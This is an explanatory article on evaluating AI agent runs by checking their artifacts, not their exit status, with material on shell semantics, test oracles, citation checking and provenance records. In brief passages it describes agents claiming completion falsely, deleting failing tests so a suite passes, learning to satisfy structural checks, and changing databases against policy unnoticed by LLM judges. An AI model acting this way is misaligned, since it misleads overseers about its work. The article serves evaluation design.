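# Judging AI agent runs by the artifacts they produce rather than by exit status

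## What exit status reports and what a valid artifact is

An AI agent is a language model that works on a task by running commands, editing files and calling other software, sometimes for hours unattended. The easiest way to judge whether a run succeeded is to check its exit status, a small integer that a process returns when it ends. By convention, 0 means success and any other value means failure. The alternative is to open and check the artifact the run produced, such as the file, patch or report the user wanted. The two methods can disagree, because a run can end with status 0 but leave an empty file, or end with an error after saving everything the user asked for.

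The second method, artifact-valid completion, counts a run as a success only if the required artifacts exist and pass stated checks. Zhou and Chan (2026) used the term in *ADEMA* for the main outcome in their tests of a system that coordinates several language-model agents on long writing and coding tasks. They chose this outcome because they wanted to measure more than process exit status.

### Who sets the number

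A program sets its own exit status by passing a number to the operating system's exit function. The process that started the program, called its parent, collects the number. The parent is often a shell, the program that reads and runs command lines. Nothing checks the number against the program's work before the parent receives it. The Open Group (2024), the consortium that publishes the POSIX standard for Unix-like systems, allows a program to pass any value, but the most common ways of collecting it return only the lowest eight bits. If a program counted 256 errors and returned that count, its parent would receive 0.

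Commands return zero for success, which looks backwards. GNU's *Exit Status*, a page in the manual for the Bash shell, explains that a command needs one unambiguous way to indicate success and many ways to indicate different failures. GNU's *Exit status*, the matching page for the basic command-line tools, lists fourteen exceptions, which return additional values or attach other meanings to 0 and 1. For example, `test` can return 1 merely because a condition is false.

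Even a carefully written program can return 0 for a file it never finished. Programs hold output in memory and write it in batches, and the exit function writes the last batch after the program has chosen its status. The Open Group warns that the program cannot detect whether that last write worked, and recommends writing everything out before exiting with a success code.

### How one status replaces another

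Agents mostly send lines of shell, and the shell works out one status for a whole line from the statuses of its parts. The rules in The Open Group's chapter on the shell are exact, and several of them discard failures:

- A pipeline feeds the output of one command into the next, as in `build | tee log`. It returns the status of the rightmost command, so a crash in `build` disappears unless someone has switched on an option called `pipefail`.
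- Commands separated by semicolons return the status of the last one. So does a shell function, and so, ordinarily, does a script.
- A command sent to the background with `&` returns 0 at once, whatever happens to it later.
- `build || true` returns 0 whether or not `build` works, because the shell runs `true` after a failure and keeps the status of that.
- A loop over an empty list returns 0 having done nothing.

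When a command redirects its output, as in `build > table.csv`, the shell creates an empty `table.csv`, or empties an existing one, before it starts `build`. The file exists even if `build` crashes, so its existence doesn't show that `build` succeeded.

A signal from outside the program can also end it, in which case Bash reports status 128+N, where N is the signal number. Time limits usually work by sending a signal too. The Open Group's *timeout* describes a utility, new in the 2024 edition of the standard, that starts a command, sends it a termination signal when the limit passes, and then returns 124. If the command ends sooner, `timeout` returns the command's own status. An option makes it return that status even after the limit, so a program that catches the signal and exits with 0 will look like one that finished in time. GNU's *timeout* also documents 124 for a timeout, and 137 for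 a forced kill.

| Status | Usual meaning |
|---|---|
| 0 | The program returned its success value |
| 124 | `timeout` reached its limit |
| 125 | `timeout` itself failed |
| 126 | The shell found the command but could not run it |
| 127 | The shell found no such command |
| 137 | A kill signal ended the process (128+9) |
| 143 | A termination signal ended the process (128+15) |

A 124 or a 137 shows that something cut the run off. It carries no information about what the run had saved by then.

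### What an agent run consists of

The model in an agent only produces text. The harness is the ordinary software around it that runs the model's commands, returns their output and determines when the run ends. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how this works in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The harness sends the model the user's request and its own instructions. If the model replies with a request to use a tool, such as a shell command, the harness runs the command, adds the output to the text so far and queries the model again. The loop stops when the model replies with a message for the user instead.

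The stopping rule therefore depends on the form of the reply. Bolin notes that a software agent's main output is often the code it writes on the user's machine, but every turn ends with a message, which may be a follow-up question. The loop he describes doesn't require the harness to open the file the user requested.

A closing message such as "the report is ready" is a completion claim, the agent's statement that the task is done. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* distinguishes such claims from the outcome, which is the state of the environment when the run ends. In its example, a flight-booking agent may finish by telling the customer the flight is booked, but the outcome is whether a reservation exists in the database.

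One agent run produces many exit statuses. Each line of shell the agent issues returns one, and some lines start several programs that each return their own. The harness returns another when it ends. If a scheduling script or `timeout` started the harness, that wrapper returns the last status, which may be the only one a monitoring system stores.

The harness's own exit code also has a limited meaning. According to its documentation, Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, exits with 0 on success and a non-zero code on failure, so that scripts can branch on the result. But if the configuration for an external tool server is invalid, Claude Code continues without that server and exits with 0, and the user has to read a separate field to learn that the tool never loaded. Claude Code also stops any shell command still running in the background about five seconds after the final result, once its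 input has closed, so a long build that the agent left running may never write its file.

The names of checks in evaluation software need the same careful reading. Microsoft's *Grader*, a documentation page for the evaluation tool Vally, describes a check named `exit-success` that passes whenever the agent produced some output. A stricter check, `completed`, also requires a record free of error events and at least one finished turn. Neither check examines a requested file. Google Cloud's record format for agent tasks has separate fields for status and output artifacts, which seems the better design because a record can then show a mismatch between the two.

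### Valid, complete, inspectable

An artifact is anything a run leaves behind that someone can examine afterwards, such as a file, a patch, a report, a dataset, or a changed database record. *Agentic Artifact Creation* (Wang, Hao and colleagues, 2026), a survey of systems that build artifacts, uses the word only for a deliverable that somebody produced intentionally and for a purpose. The wider sense is more useful for judging runs because it includes the logs and intermediate files that a reviewer needs to trace a result.

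A *valid* artifact passes the checks stated for it. For example, a table must parse and have the named columns, a patch must apply to the code, and a document must open. Validity is relative to these checks, which always leave something out. Wang and colleagues call validity only partially observable because different checks cover different criteria, some arrive late, and a passing result can become outdated if the agent later revises the artifact.

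A *complete* artifact has every part the task requires, and a complete delivery has every required artifact. Completeness is separate from whether the file format is valid, since a report that breaks off on its first page can still be a valid PDF.

An *inspectable* artifact is one that a person or program other than the agent can open, identify as the product of this run, and trace back to its inputs. A file path in the agent's closing message alone doesn't make this possible. The *Bioinfoysis Technical Report* (2026) describes an agent system for scientific data analysis that checks each file path the agent reports. The system confirms that the file exists inside the permitted workspace, and an invalid path triggers a correction. Before marking the run complete, the system freezes the public files and records each one's path, type, size and content hash (a short fingerprint that changes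 if the contents change). A reviewer can use this record months later to confirm that a file is the one the run produced.

An artifact can meet all three demands and still be wrong. *AgentSWE* (2026), a benchmark in which coding agents build other agents, grades an execution only after it passes a validity check. Of the 113 graded executions, 33 broke a requirement serious enough to cap the score, and the cap determined the final score in 15 of those.

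### Four runs of one task

Suppose a user gives an agent twelve monthly sales files and asks for a two-page report and a data table, `table.csv`, with one row per month. The report should name the month with the highest revenue and describe the trend. The stated checks are that both files open, the table has twelve rows, each with a number in the revenue column, and the report has two pages and the required headings.

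In run A the agent does all of this correctly, announces that it has finished, and the harness exits with 0.

In run B the agent sends the line `python build.py > table.csv; python report.py`. The shell creates an empty `table.csv`, and then the first script crashes. The second script reads the sales files directly, writes a sound report and returns 0, so the whole line returns 0. This is a false return, meaning a command that returns status 0 without having performed the requested action. The agent announces that both files are ready, and the harness exits with 0. The check for twelve rows fails, though a check that the table exists would pass.

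Run C produces a correct table and a two-page report with every required heading. But the script behind the report sorted the revenue figures as text, which put 98,000 above 112,000, so the report names the wrong month. Every stated check still passes, and the harness exits with 0.

In run D, both files are correct and saved, and the agent has reported that it is done. The last line of the wrapper script then calls an upload tool that isn't installed on the machine. The shell returns 127, the script exits with that status, and the monitoring system records a failure.

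| | Run A | Run B | Run C | Run D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Did the process end normally? | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Did the agent claim completion? | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Do the artifacts pass their checks? | yes | no | yes | yes |
| Are the artifacts right? | yes | no | no | yes |

No two rows of the table match, so the answer to one of the four questions can't be used as the answer to another. Runs A, B and C succeed if judged by exit status (the first question), and A, C and D succeed if judged by artifact-valid completion (the third). The user would accept only A and D. The runs are hypothetical, and how often each kind occurs in practice would have to be measured.

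Run D closely resembles a real case. *When Exit Codes Lie* (Bob, 2026), a blog post about running coding agents unattended, describes a Codex session that committed two fixes, pushed them to the shared repository and then exited with 126. The monitoring system logged a failure. This was a false failure, meaning a run recorded as failed because of its exit status even though the work was delivered. To correct this, Bob counted new commits after each run and treated any run with at least one as a success, unless it exited with 124. This handles the Codex case, but a commit count shows only that the agent committed something, so a wrong fix also counts as a success. The exception for 124 is also hard to reconcile with the post's own argument that an agent killed by a time limit after committing its work did better than one that finished and produced nothing.

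A non-zero status can also be accurate. In *AgentSWE*, an error exit may follow a programming mistake, a rejected model response, a failure in an external tool or a failed self-check. Nearly half of the executions that failed the gate crashed within a second. Among the rest, most often the agent's own check had rejected its output and the agent had reported the failure, as a user would want.

Runs B and C are both false successes, meaning that each claims completion but an independent check contradicts the claim. An independent check is a test of the outcome that the agent neither wrote nor can alter. Counting rows is enough for run B, but run C needs a check that tests for the correct month. *Selecting and Composing Agent Design Patterns* (2026) defines *C* as 1 if a run claims completion and *O* as 1 if the final artifact satisfies an external test, with each 0 otherwise. An accepted completion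 is then *C* × *O*, and a false success is *C* × (1 − *O*). Exit status appears in neither formula. One of the study's tasks resembles run C, in that a meaningful map of the wrong thing can pass the running system's image check and still fail the external test.

The same study adds a third quantity, *R*, for runs in which the task's rules permit a refusal or an early stop and the agent carries it out correctly. Some requests should produce no artifact, such as an update the user has no authority to make. These runs count as correctly resolved but never as completed tasks. Counting them separately keeps a system that refuses everything from looking useful.

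## Why the end of a process cannot show that a task is done

Network designers encountered the same mismatch between exit status and outcome in file transfers as we saw in the four sales-report runs. Saltzer, Reed and Clark (1984) gave a general reason for it in *End-to-End Arguments in System Design*. They argued that a communication system can't fully provide certain functions for the applications that use it, because only the applications at the two ends have the knowledge those functions require. Lower layers can at best provide partial versions of these functions to improve performance.

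### Checking at the endpoint

The main example in "End-to-End Arguments in System Design" is a program that copies a file from computer A to computer B. The program reads the file from A's disk and passes it to the network software, which splits it into packets. The network carries the packets to B, where software reassembles the data and the program writes the file to disk. The disk can return bad data, any of the programs can make a mistake while copying, the processor or memory can have a brief fault, the network can lose or alter a packet, and either machine can crash halfway. Except for a crash, most of these faults can leave every step looking normal to the next one.

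A designer could make each step more reliable. Saltzer and colleagues thought this unpromising because every program along the way would have to be correct, including those written by other people. They preferred to check the result. After the transfer, the program on B reads the file back from B's disk, computes a checksum (a short number derived from the contents) and sends it to A, which compares it with the checksum of the original. If the two differ, the transfer starts again.

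Even if the network were perfectly reliable, the other faults would remain, so the program would still need the final comparison. A more reliable network only reduces the number of retries.

Programmers at MIT assumed that files arrived intact because their network verified a checksum on every packet at each hop between gateways, the machines that linked its parts. But nothing protected the data while a gateway held it in memory, and one faulty gateway swapped a pair of bytes about once in every million bytes. These errors corrupted some of an operating system's source files, and the files' owners had to compare them by hand with old listings.

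"End-to-End Arguments in System Design" gives the example of the ARPANET, the forerunner of the internet, which notified the sender whenever it delivered a message to the receiving machine. Applications found little use for this notice, since a machine can receive a message and still fail to act on it. They needed the receiving application itself to reply "I did it" or "I didn't."

An exit status of 0 from an agent harness shows only that the loop reached its end, much as the ARPANET's delivery notice showed only that a message had arrived. The agent's closing message is closer to a confirmation that the task is done, since it comes from the program that did the work, but a model can write "the report is ready" without opening the report. In the file transfer, by contrast, computer B calculates its checksum from the file on its disk, and computer A compares it with the original.

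Lower-level checks are still useful. If a network drops one message in a hundred, the chance that a whole file arrives falls exponentially with its length, so a program that checked only at the end would spend most of its time restarting long transfers. *Capability Advertisement as a Market for Lemons* (2026) gives the corresponding formula for chains of agents. If step *k* succeeds with probability *r* and a check catches a fraction *v* of its errors, the step's effective success rate becomes 1 − (1 − *r*)(1 − *v*). Ten steps that each succeed 95% of the time produce a correct result about 60% of the time. Catching 80% of the errors at each step raises this to about 90%. The calculation optimistically assumes that failures are independent and that the agent repairs every error a check catches.

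Saltzer and colleagues called their argument a guideline rather than an absolute rule, partly because the ends can be hard to identify. Two people on a phone call can ask each other to repeat a garbled word, but someone listening to a recorded message can't. Similarly, a user at the keyboard will probably open an agent's output file and complain if it's wrong, but nobody opens the file when an overnight run feeds another job, so somebody has to build in a check.

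In a file transfer, the copy must match the original, which the sending computer still has. A user who asks an agent for a sales report has no original to compare it with. We can therefore use the end-to-end argument to decide where to check an agent's work, but not what to check for.

### Ending and being right are separate facts

*An Axiomatic Basis for Computer Programming* (Hoare, 1969) introduced a notation for what a program should achieve. *P* {*Q*} *R* means that if the precondition *P* is true before program *Q* starts, the postcondition *R* will be true when *Q* finishes. In the sales task, *P* might be that the twelve monthly files are in the folder, and *R* that `table.csv` has one correct row per month.

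Hoare's example divides *x* by *y* through repeated subtraction. A remainder *r* starts at *x* and a quotient *q* starts at 0. While *y* is at most *r*, the program subtracts *y* from *r* and adds 1 to *q*. For 17 divided by 5, *r* goes from 17 to 12, 7 and 2, and *q* ends at 3. Hoare proved that when the program finishes, *x* = *r* + *y* × *q* and *r* is less than *y*.

If *y* is 0, the subtraction never reduces *r* and the program runs forever. The theorem is still true because it only describes the results of runs that end. Hoare acknowledged this and told readers to add the proviso "provided that the program successfully terminates." *Axiomatic Approach to Total Correctness of Programs*, by Manna and Pnueli, distinguishes partial correctness, where a program gives correct results whenever it terminates, from total correctness, where it also has to terminate.

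A program can also end normally with the wrong result. If *q* starts at 1 instead of 0, the division program ends normally for every non-zero *y* but gives the wrong quotient each time. Proving that a program ends therefore doesn't prove that its postcondition holds. Observing a normal ending is even weaker evidence because it covers only one run.

Hoare also suggested a division of labour that suits agents rather well. He thought programmers should prove that results are correct if the program finishes, and rely on the system to warn them when it has to abandon a run, for instance because of a storage or time limit. A non-zero exit status can serve as that warning, but establishing *R* is a separate job.

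His method also works only if someone can describe the user's intentions rigorously. Better proof technology doesn't remove this condition. *AI with Authority, from Application to Silicon* (2026) describes a workflow in which an agent returns an implementation, a specification and a machine-checked proof that the implementation meets the specification. Because the proof is of little use if the specification is wrong, the agent also returns certificates that restate the specification in simpler terms. A person still has to read the specification and decide whether it describes what they wanted.

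### Someone has to supply the criterion

Software testers call the source of the criterion for judging output a test oracle. In a 1981 passage quoted on the testing blog DevelopSense, William Howden wrote that testing requires an external mechanism for checking output, such as a table, hand-calculated values or an informal description of requirements. *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing* (Barr, Harman and colleagues, 2015) calls an oracle sound if everything it accepts is right, and complete if it accepts everything that is right. In general no oracle can be both, and outside trivial cases nobody has a full account of what is right to compare it with.

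Barr and colleagues class crash detection as an implicit oracle, one that needs no knowledge of what a program is for. It identifies some behaviour as certain failure, at least in a given context, and leaves everything else undecided. Exit status works well for this limited purpose. But it is neither sound nor complete as a test of success, because treating 0 as success means accepting the sales run with the empty table and rejecting the run that failed only at the upload.

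Drawing on a project in which coding agents wrote a whole operating system, *TinyMonOS* (2026) warns that a test that only checks for errors misses defects that don't raise one. It advises developers to state the expected output and compare it with the actual output. Code that writes data in the wrong format may still read that data back correctly, so the remedy is to test it against something the agent didn't write, such as the Linux kernel.

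The expected output of most agent tasks is hard to state. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) points out that the same request can have many acceptable answers, and that a product manager and a technical lead may need different ones. Benchmarks store a reference outcome for each task. A company running an agent for real customers usually has no reference outcome, so it may ask another language model to read the transcript and judge whether the task was done.

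*When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (Im, 2026) tested whether a model judging conversations can replace the reference outcome, using 2,160 simulated airline and retail conversations. The judge gave the same verdict 98.2% of the time when it saw a conversation twice, but it agreed with the benchmark's scoring only 56.2% of the time. Human annotators confirmed 11 cases in which the agent changed the database against policy, for example by cancelling a reservation it should have refused to cancel. The judge passed 10 or 11 of them, depending on what it could read. A stronger model still passed 6. Given the policy document, the stronger model failed all 11, but it also failed most of the correct conversations.

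A simple rule also caught all 11. It compared whether the task called for a database change with whether one occurred, but it took the first fact from the benchmark's answer key, which the judge didn't have. The result is therefore better evidence of how much a criterion helps than of rules beating models, and a live service would need another source for the criterion.

Benchmark oracles can be faulty too. *When Agent Evaluation Becomes Unreliable* (2026) describes a set of checks for finding such faults and tests them on 21 deliberately defective variants of a scoring function in each of three domains. The checks detected 56 of the 63 combinations, and six more were unresolved. A sensible precaution is to let an oracle return "unknown". The evaluation tool in *AuditKIT* (2026) has separate verdicts for success, failure, unknown and error, and never lets a model's judgment that the task is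 complete override a verified oracle.

### A thousand invented runs

As a made-up example, suppose that 600 of 1,000 agent runs produce the right result and 400 don't. Almost all of the right runs exit with status 0, but so do most of the wrong ones. A structural check, which looks at the form of the files, passes 588 of the right runs and 160 of the wrong ones.

| Runs counted as successes | Right | Wrong | Total | Share right |
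|---|---|---|---|---|
| All runs | 600 | 400 | 1,000 | 60.0% |
| Exit status 0 | 570 | 330 | 900 | 63.3% |
| Pass the structural check | 588 | 160 | 748 | 78.6% |
| Pass it after agents learn to satisfy it | 588 | 320 | 908 | 64.8% |

An exit status of 0 raises the chance that a run is right from 60% to only 63.3%, because wrong runs exit with 0 nearly as often (82.5%) as right ones (95%). But a dashboard based on exit status would show a 90% success rate.

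The structural check does better because it rejects 240 of the 400 wrong runs. If the two signals err independently among right runs and among wrong runs, also requiring an exit status of 0 would raise the share of accepted runs that are right slightly, from 78.6% to 80.9%, but would reject about 29 more right runs.

In the last row, agents have learned to produce files that satisfy the check. Twice as many wrong runs pass as before, which makes the check barely better than exit status. The pass rate has risen from 74.8% to 90.8% even though the number of right runs is still 600.

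A non-zero exit status is informative here, since 70 of the 100 runs that return one are wrong, compared with 40% of runs overall. An exit status of 0 would be much stronger evidence of success if fewer wrong runs returned it. If only 40 of them had, 93.4% of the exit-0 runs would be right. The theory shows that exit status *can* be weak evidence. Whether it is weak in practice depends on how often commands return 0 without doing the work, which has to be measured.

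### What exit status has going for it

Exit status is convenient because every ordinary command returns one, collecting it takes almost no effort, and schedulers and build systems already act on it. It also doesn't require anyone to write a criterion for each new task. An artifact check does, and its author may forget a requirement or add one the user never wanted. For someone running thousands of varied jobs, a rough signal on all of them may be more useful than a careful check on a few.

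A single integer is also harder to misread than a paragraph of prose, but it can still be misread. GitHub's *Exit codes*, a documentation page for the code-analysis tool CodeQL, defines 1 as a valid answer of "no" and 2 as something going wrong. A script that treats every non-zero status alike would confuse a "no" with a broken checker.

Developers can also make an agent's exit status more accurate. In *The pipeline that succeeded without doing the work*, ConnectOnion, which makes an agent framework, describes four agent jobs scheduled to run in sequence overnight. The first reached its iteration limit and printed "Task incomplete," but it exited with 0, so the scheduler started the other three. ConnectOnion changed the program to return a non-zero status at that limit. The program still saves the partial work, and a separate outcome field records why it stopped.

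Some agent tools use different exit codes to show why a run ended. Google's *Headless mode reference* for its Gemini command-line agent lists 53 for exceeding the turn limit and 42 for invalid input. Claude Code returns the usual 143 after a termination signal and, according to Anthropic's documentation, records no result for the unfinished turn.

This fix is easy and well worth making, as it would have stopped ConnectOnion's three later jobs. But it can only cover reasons for stopping that the harness detects. In ConnectOnion's scheme, a turn that ends on its own gets the outcome "natural" and the status 0. The sales run with the empty table and the one with the wrong month would both end that way.

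### Whose status, and whose check

Defenders of exit status also rightly point out that a program that validates an artifact often reports its result through its own exit status. Judging a run by its artifacts may then depend on whether the validator returned 0.

In Claude Code, a user can set a goal, a condition that keeps the agent working until a second model judges that it holds. Anthropic suggests choosing one measurable end state, such as a test result or "a build exit code," and stating how the agent should prove it. One suggested proof is "npm test exits 0," where `npm test` is the usual command for running a JavaScript project's tests.

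The advice is compatible with the end-to-end argument because the exit status it refers to comes from the test process, which runs after the work and examines the result. The agent's own harness could return 0 whether or not the tests passed.

But the second model reads only the conversation and doesn't run commands or open files, so it depends on what the agent has put there. If the agent runs `npm test | tail -5` to shorten the output, an exit status of 0 ordinarily comes from `tail` and doesn't show whether the tests passed.

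In OpenAI's Codex, the working model itself marks the goal complete. *Using Goals in Codex* requires a comparison with files, tests, logs or other evidence first, and it doesn't count reaching a budget limit as success. Sean Brownell of the software company Sprinklr told VentureBeat that the model doing the work is the worst judge of whether it is done. He may be right, but Im's forbidden database changes show that a separate judge isn't enough. The judge also needs access to the outcome and a criterion for judging it.

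Claude Code users can run a check without relying on the agent by writing a hook, a script that the harness starts at a set moment. If a hook attached to the end of a turn exits with 2, the harness sends the agent back to work. But a validator's status can get lost in all the ways that an agent's can. Anthropic warns that exiting with 1, the conventional Unix failure code, normally blocks nothing. If the script is missing, the agent can finish unchecked. A wrapper script that does something else after the check can also replace the check's status with 0.

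Who wrote the test also matters. An agent that is allowed to edit the test files can make `npm test` exit with 0 by deleting the failing test. Anthropic's guidance therefore recommends constraints such as "no other test file is modified." Even an honest agent tends to write tests for the problems it thought of. In *TinyMonOS*, booting the complete system exposed defects that the build tools' tests had not covered.

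So the dispute is only superficially about exit codes versus files. What matters is which process returned the 0 and who wrote the check behind it:

| Process that returned 0 | What the 0 supports |
|---|---|
| The script that builds the table | The script chose to return its success value |
| The agent's harness | The run ended without an error the harness detects |
| Tests the agent wrote | The result meets the agent's own expectations |
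| A validator the user wrote and the agent can't alter | The result meets the checks the user stated |

To catch the sales report that names the wrong month, the user's validator would have to recompute the monthly totals from the twelve original files.

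## How artifacts are checked: structure, references and chains

A validator that recomputes monthly totals from the original files is one of the stronger checks a user can write. Most automatic systems rely on weaker checks that take less effort. The table lists nine checks, roughly from weakest to strongest.

| Check | What it catches | What it wrongly passes | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output isn't empty | A crash before the first write | An error message saved as the report | Almost nothing |
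| Expected file exists | A missing or misnamed file | An empty file, or one left over from an earlier run | Almost nothing |
| File parses or compiles | Broken or cut-off files | A well-formed file with invented contents | Seconds, or minutes for a large program |
| File meets a schema or has the required sections | Missing columns, rows or headings | Headings over filler, wrong values in the right columns | Someone has to write the schema |
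| References resolve | Dead links and invented works | Real works that don't support the sentence | One lookup per reference |
| References support the claims | Misread or irrelevant sources | Passages quoted without their context | Full texts and a reader |
| Hashes and logs link the file to its inputs | Swapped, altered or outdated files | A faithful record of wrong work | Recording throughout the run |
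| A fresh run reproduces it | Results edited by hand, missing software | A repeatable mistake | About as much as the original run |
| Content agrees with a reference | Wrong answers | Errors that the reference shares | Someone has to produce the reference |

The order is loose, since a report with fully reproducible results can still contain a dead link. The checks down to "references resolve" are structural proxies, which test an artifact's form rather than its correctness. Designers often combine several into one score, as Zhou and Chan did with the four-part completeness score in *ADEMA*.

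Checking only that an artifact exists can greatly overstate how often agents succeed. In *StructureClaw*, Qin, Gu and colleagues (2026) gave agents a description of a beam, truss or building frame and asked them to build a computer model of it and run an engineering analysis. Their check that a model exists requires only a minimum number of nodes and elements, and their check that a report exists requires only more than 100 characters. A stricter check matches every node, member, support and load against a reference model. When the agents had only general guidance, 87.0% of 1,350 runs produced a model, but only 25.0% matched the reference and 22.0% passed every check. The real success rate may be somewhat higher than 22.0%, because the strict check also rejects sound models that divide the structure differently.

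Even an artifact that meets every stated requirement may be poor. *VisualArtifactSpec 1.0* (Ouyang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) scores slides, graphics, videos and web pages separately on explicit requirements and on quality. It groups the requirements, and a group earns points only if every item in it passes. Across nine agent setups, quality ratings accounted for 73.4% of the gap between the best and worst scores, partly because quality can move the total by 100 points and requirements by only 50. Sensibly, the method freezes the submitted files before judging them, and if an agent runs out of time, it judges whatever the agent had saved.

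### Presence, existence and support

A reference involves three separate facts: a citation is present, the cited work exists, and the work supports the sentence that cites it.

The presence of references is the easiest thing to check. A program searches the text for citation marks and matches each one to an entry in the reference list, so a citation to an invented paper passes if the list includes that paper.

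To check that a cited paper exists, a program has to consult a source outside the document. *AI's Capability in Assisting Scientific Research in Physics, Astrophysics, and Cosmology I* (2026) describes a procedure that looks up the reference's DOI, the permanent identifier that publishers give a paper, and compares the reference's title, first author, year and journal with the record in Crossref, a registry of published works. If the DOI doesn't work, the procedure follows the reference's link, finds the real DOI there and repeats the comparison. The comparison matters because a DOI and a link in the same reference can both open but lead to different papers.

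Citation checkers differ in how closely a citation must match a database record. *CiteAudit* (2026) counts a citation as real only if the title, authors, identifier, venue and year all match, and labels everything else fake. *CiteCheck* (2026) uses three labels: exact, minor for a real work with some wrong details, and major for a work it can't find. The three labels are more useful to someone deciding what to do next, because a wrong year needs a correction, while an invented paper leaves the sentence that cites it without a source.

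Invented references can be hard to tell from genuine ones. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026), a study of references in computing education papers, found that many invented references recombine details of real publications. All 17 that it identified had some made-up author names, but seven also listed at least one correct author. Strict matching against publishers' records can also reject genuine references, because those records sometimes disagree with the finished papers. The study recommends that tools flag suspicious references for a person to check and explain why.

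A citation can fail because its source doesn't exist or because the source doesn't support the claim, and a test for one problem may miss the other. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) notes that existing benchmarks for research agents check whether a source supports a claim but not whether the cited web addresses exist. *CiteCheck* checks whether sources exist and explicitly excludes whether they support the claim.

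Support is much harder to establish than the other two, because a person or program has to read the source. *RefVerifier* (2026) finds open-access copies of cited papers, locates the relevant passages and predicts a verdict on each claim. It reports 71% agreement on verdicts for real manuscripts, with a median running time of 11 minutes. *sciwrite-lint* (2026) first checks whether references exist, then whether they support the claims, and then examines the works that the cited papers rely on. It also compares numbers in the text with those in the tables, and the abstract with the body.

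### Evidence ledgers

An evidence ledger records, claim by claim, what each statement in a document rests on. The version tested by Chen, Yu and Wang (2026), in *Evidence-Ledger Adjudication for Claim-Evidence Traceability*, works in four steps:

1. The ledger records a claim.
2. It attaches the evidence, such as a paper's abstract or a set of quoted sentences.
3. A model decides whether the evidence supports the claim, contradicts it, fails to establish it, or is mixed.
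4. Unless the verdict is "supports", the claim goes back to the author with a short reason.

The test used 2,335 claims from three public fact-checking datasets, with the correct labels hidden. The model chose the right verdict 67.6% of the time. It sent back 1,270 of the 1,435 claims that had a problem, and also 295 of the 900 that were fine. Of the 770 claims it left alone, 165 (21%) had a problem.

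Most claims in this test were bad, which is unlikely in an ordinary draft. Suppose a draft has 1,000 claims, 100 of them bad, and the error rates stay the same. The ledger would send back about 88 bad claims and 295 good ones, so less than a quarter of the author's rechecking would turn up a real problem. That is still less work than rechecking all 1,000. The test also supplied the evidence for each claim, whereas a working system would have to find the right passage first.

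Leaving the model fewer decisions can improve a ledger. In *Evidence-First Agentic Verification* (2026), an investigator submits each claim about an agent's work with a type of evidence and a precise location. Software retrieves the content from that location. If the claim is exact, such as a stored savings goal of $20,000, the software compares it with the retrieved value. Only claims that need interpretation go to a model, which sees only the claim and the retrieved content. If the software can't retrieve the source, it rejects the claim without judging it. The paper's example is a claim that the agent emailed a report.

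Other systems check that a claim is linked to a source, but not that the source supports it. SCEPTER, described in *Too much evidence, too little time* (2026), derives recommendations from published studies and drops any that it can't trace to at least one extracted claim and one publication. An unsupported recommendation would pass this check if it were linked to an irrelevant paper.

### Tracing a number to its source

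Numbers in a report need sources as much as sentences do, and the source is often a file the agent made itself. *Data Journalist Agent* (2026) links each reported figure to the line of the script that produced it. *NumTrace* (2026), which audits financial reports, records each number's exact location, what it measures according to the report (company, concept, period, unit and scope), what it measures according to the source, and any formula applied to it.

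These detailed checks are useful because simply searching the agent's files for a number barely works, as Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026) found in *Beyond fabrication*. They labelled 256 numbers in 18 papers written by AI research agents. Of the 53 results that lacked support, 47 appeared in the agent's files, but as a different quantity. One paper reported a standard deviation as an error rate, and another reported a timing of 1.57 seconds as a cost multiplier. Searching for the value accepted 87–95% of the unsupported numbers.

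Their own checker first finds every entry in the result files that rounds to the reported number. It then compares *C*, the set of words around the number in the paper, with *E*, the set of words in the entry's labels and file path. The score is the number of shared words divided by √(|*C* ∪ *E*| × |*C*|), where |*C* ∪ *E*| is the number of distinct words across both sets. If *C* has eight words, *E* has six and they share four, the score is 4/√(10 × 8), or about 0.45. The score must be at least 0.12 to pass. The checker then repeats the calculation with up to ten slightly different numbers, and the reported number must score higher than all of them.

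One paper reported an entropy of 0.8749, which matched an entry labelled `half_chain_entropy_bits` with a score of 0.38 and passed. Another paper reported a result of 0.1000. The agent's files contained that value 24 times, but the best match was a configuration setting with a score of 0.11, so the result didn't pass.

Human readers could trace 78 of the 85 numbers that the checker certified. But the checker certified only about a third of the traceable numbers, and most of the numbers it didn't certify were traceable too. A pass is therefore good evidence that a number is traceable, but a failure is only a reason to check it. Claude Opus 5.5, given the same candidate entries, recognised nearly all the traceable numbers but also accepted 19 of the 47 that came from the wrong source. In the part of the data kept for comparison, both methods accepted 52 numbers and were right about 51 of them.

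### Links from the output back to its inputs

An artifact chain lets a reviewer trace a final figure back to the data behind it. In the simplest chain, the agent keeps the raw file with the finished one. For example, if the agent keeps the monthly sales files with the table it built from them, a reviewer can recompute any row instead of having to trust the table.

Content hashes reveal later changes to such a pair. A program computes a short fingerprint from a file's contents and stores it. Changing a single digit in the file changes the fingerprint, so anyone can recompute it later to check whether the file has changed. A match doesn't show that the contents are right, or even which program produced them.

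Trace records show part of how an artifact was produced. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Agent Traces to Trust*, distinguish links that the harness recorded during the run, links that a person or model inferred afterwards, and links that the agent declared. A citation written by the agent is a declared link, the weakest kind. The harness can reliably log that the agent opened a paper before writing a paragraph, but deciding whether the paper supports the paragraph still takes judgment. *From Fluent to Verifiable* (2026) therefore argues that each key claim needs its own link to evidence, in addition to a log of actions. W3C PROV, the standard format for such records, describes how to record that one artifact came from another but leaves verification to whoever uses the record, as *Pramana* (2026) notes.

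Intermediate files can also become stale. *Intermediate Artifacts as First-Class Citizens* (Rosen and Rosen, 2026) gives the example of a policy memo on expanding telehealth. The memo draws on summaries of the evidence, criteria for choosing between options, and an implementation plan. After the first draft, someone adds the condition that the policy must not increase spending in its first year. This changes the criteria, so the plan, the recommendation and the memo need rebuilding, but the evidence on how patients use telehealth can stay as it is. If the agent edits only the memo, the folder still contains a plan based on the old criteria, even though every file exists, parses and has the right sections.

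A harness can detect an out-of-date output by storing the hashes of its inputs with it. Before accepting the output, the harness hashes the current inputs, and if any hash differs from the stored one, the output is out of date. In StructureClaw, each artifact can carry a similar fingerprint of its dependencies. Rosen and Rosen also propose marking each file as active or superseded, so that a later step doesn't use the wrong version.

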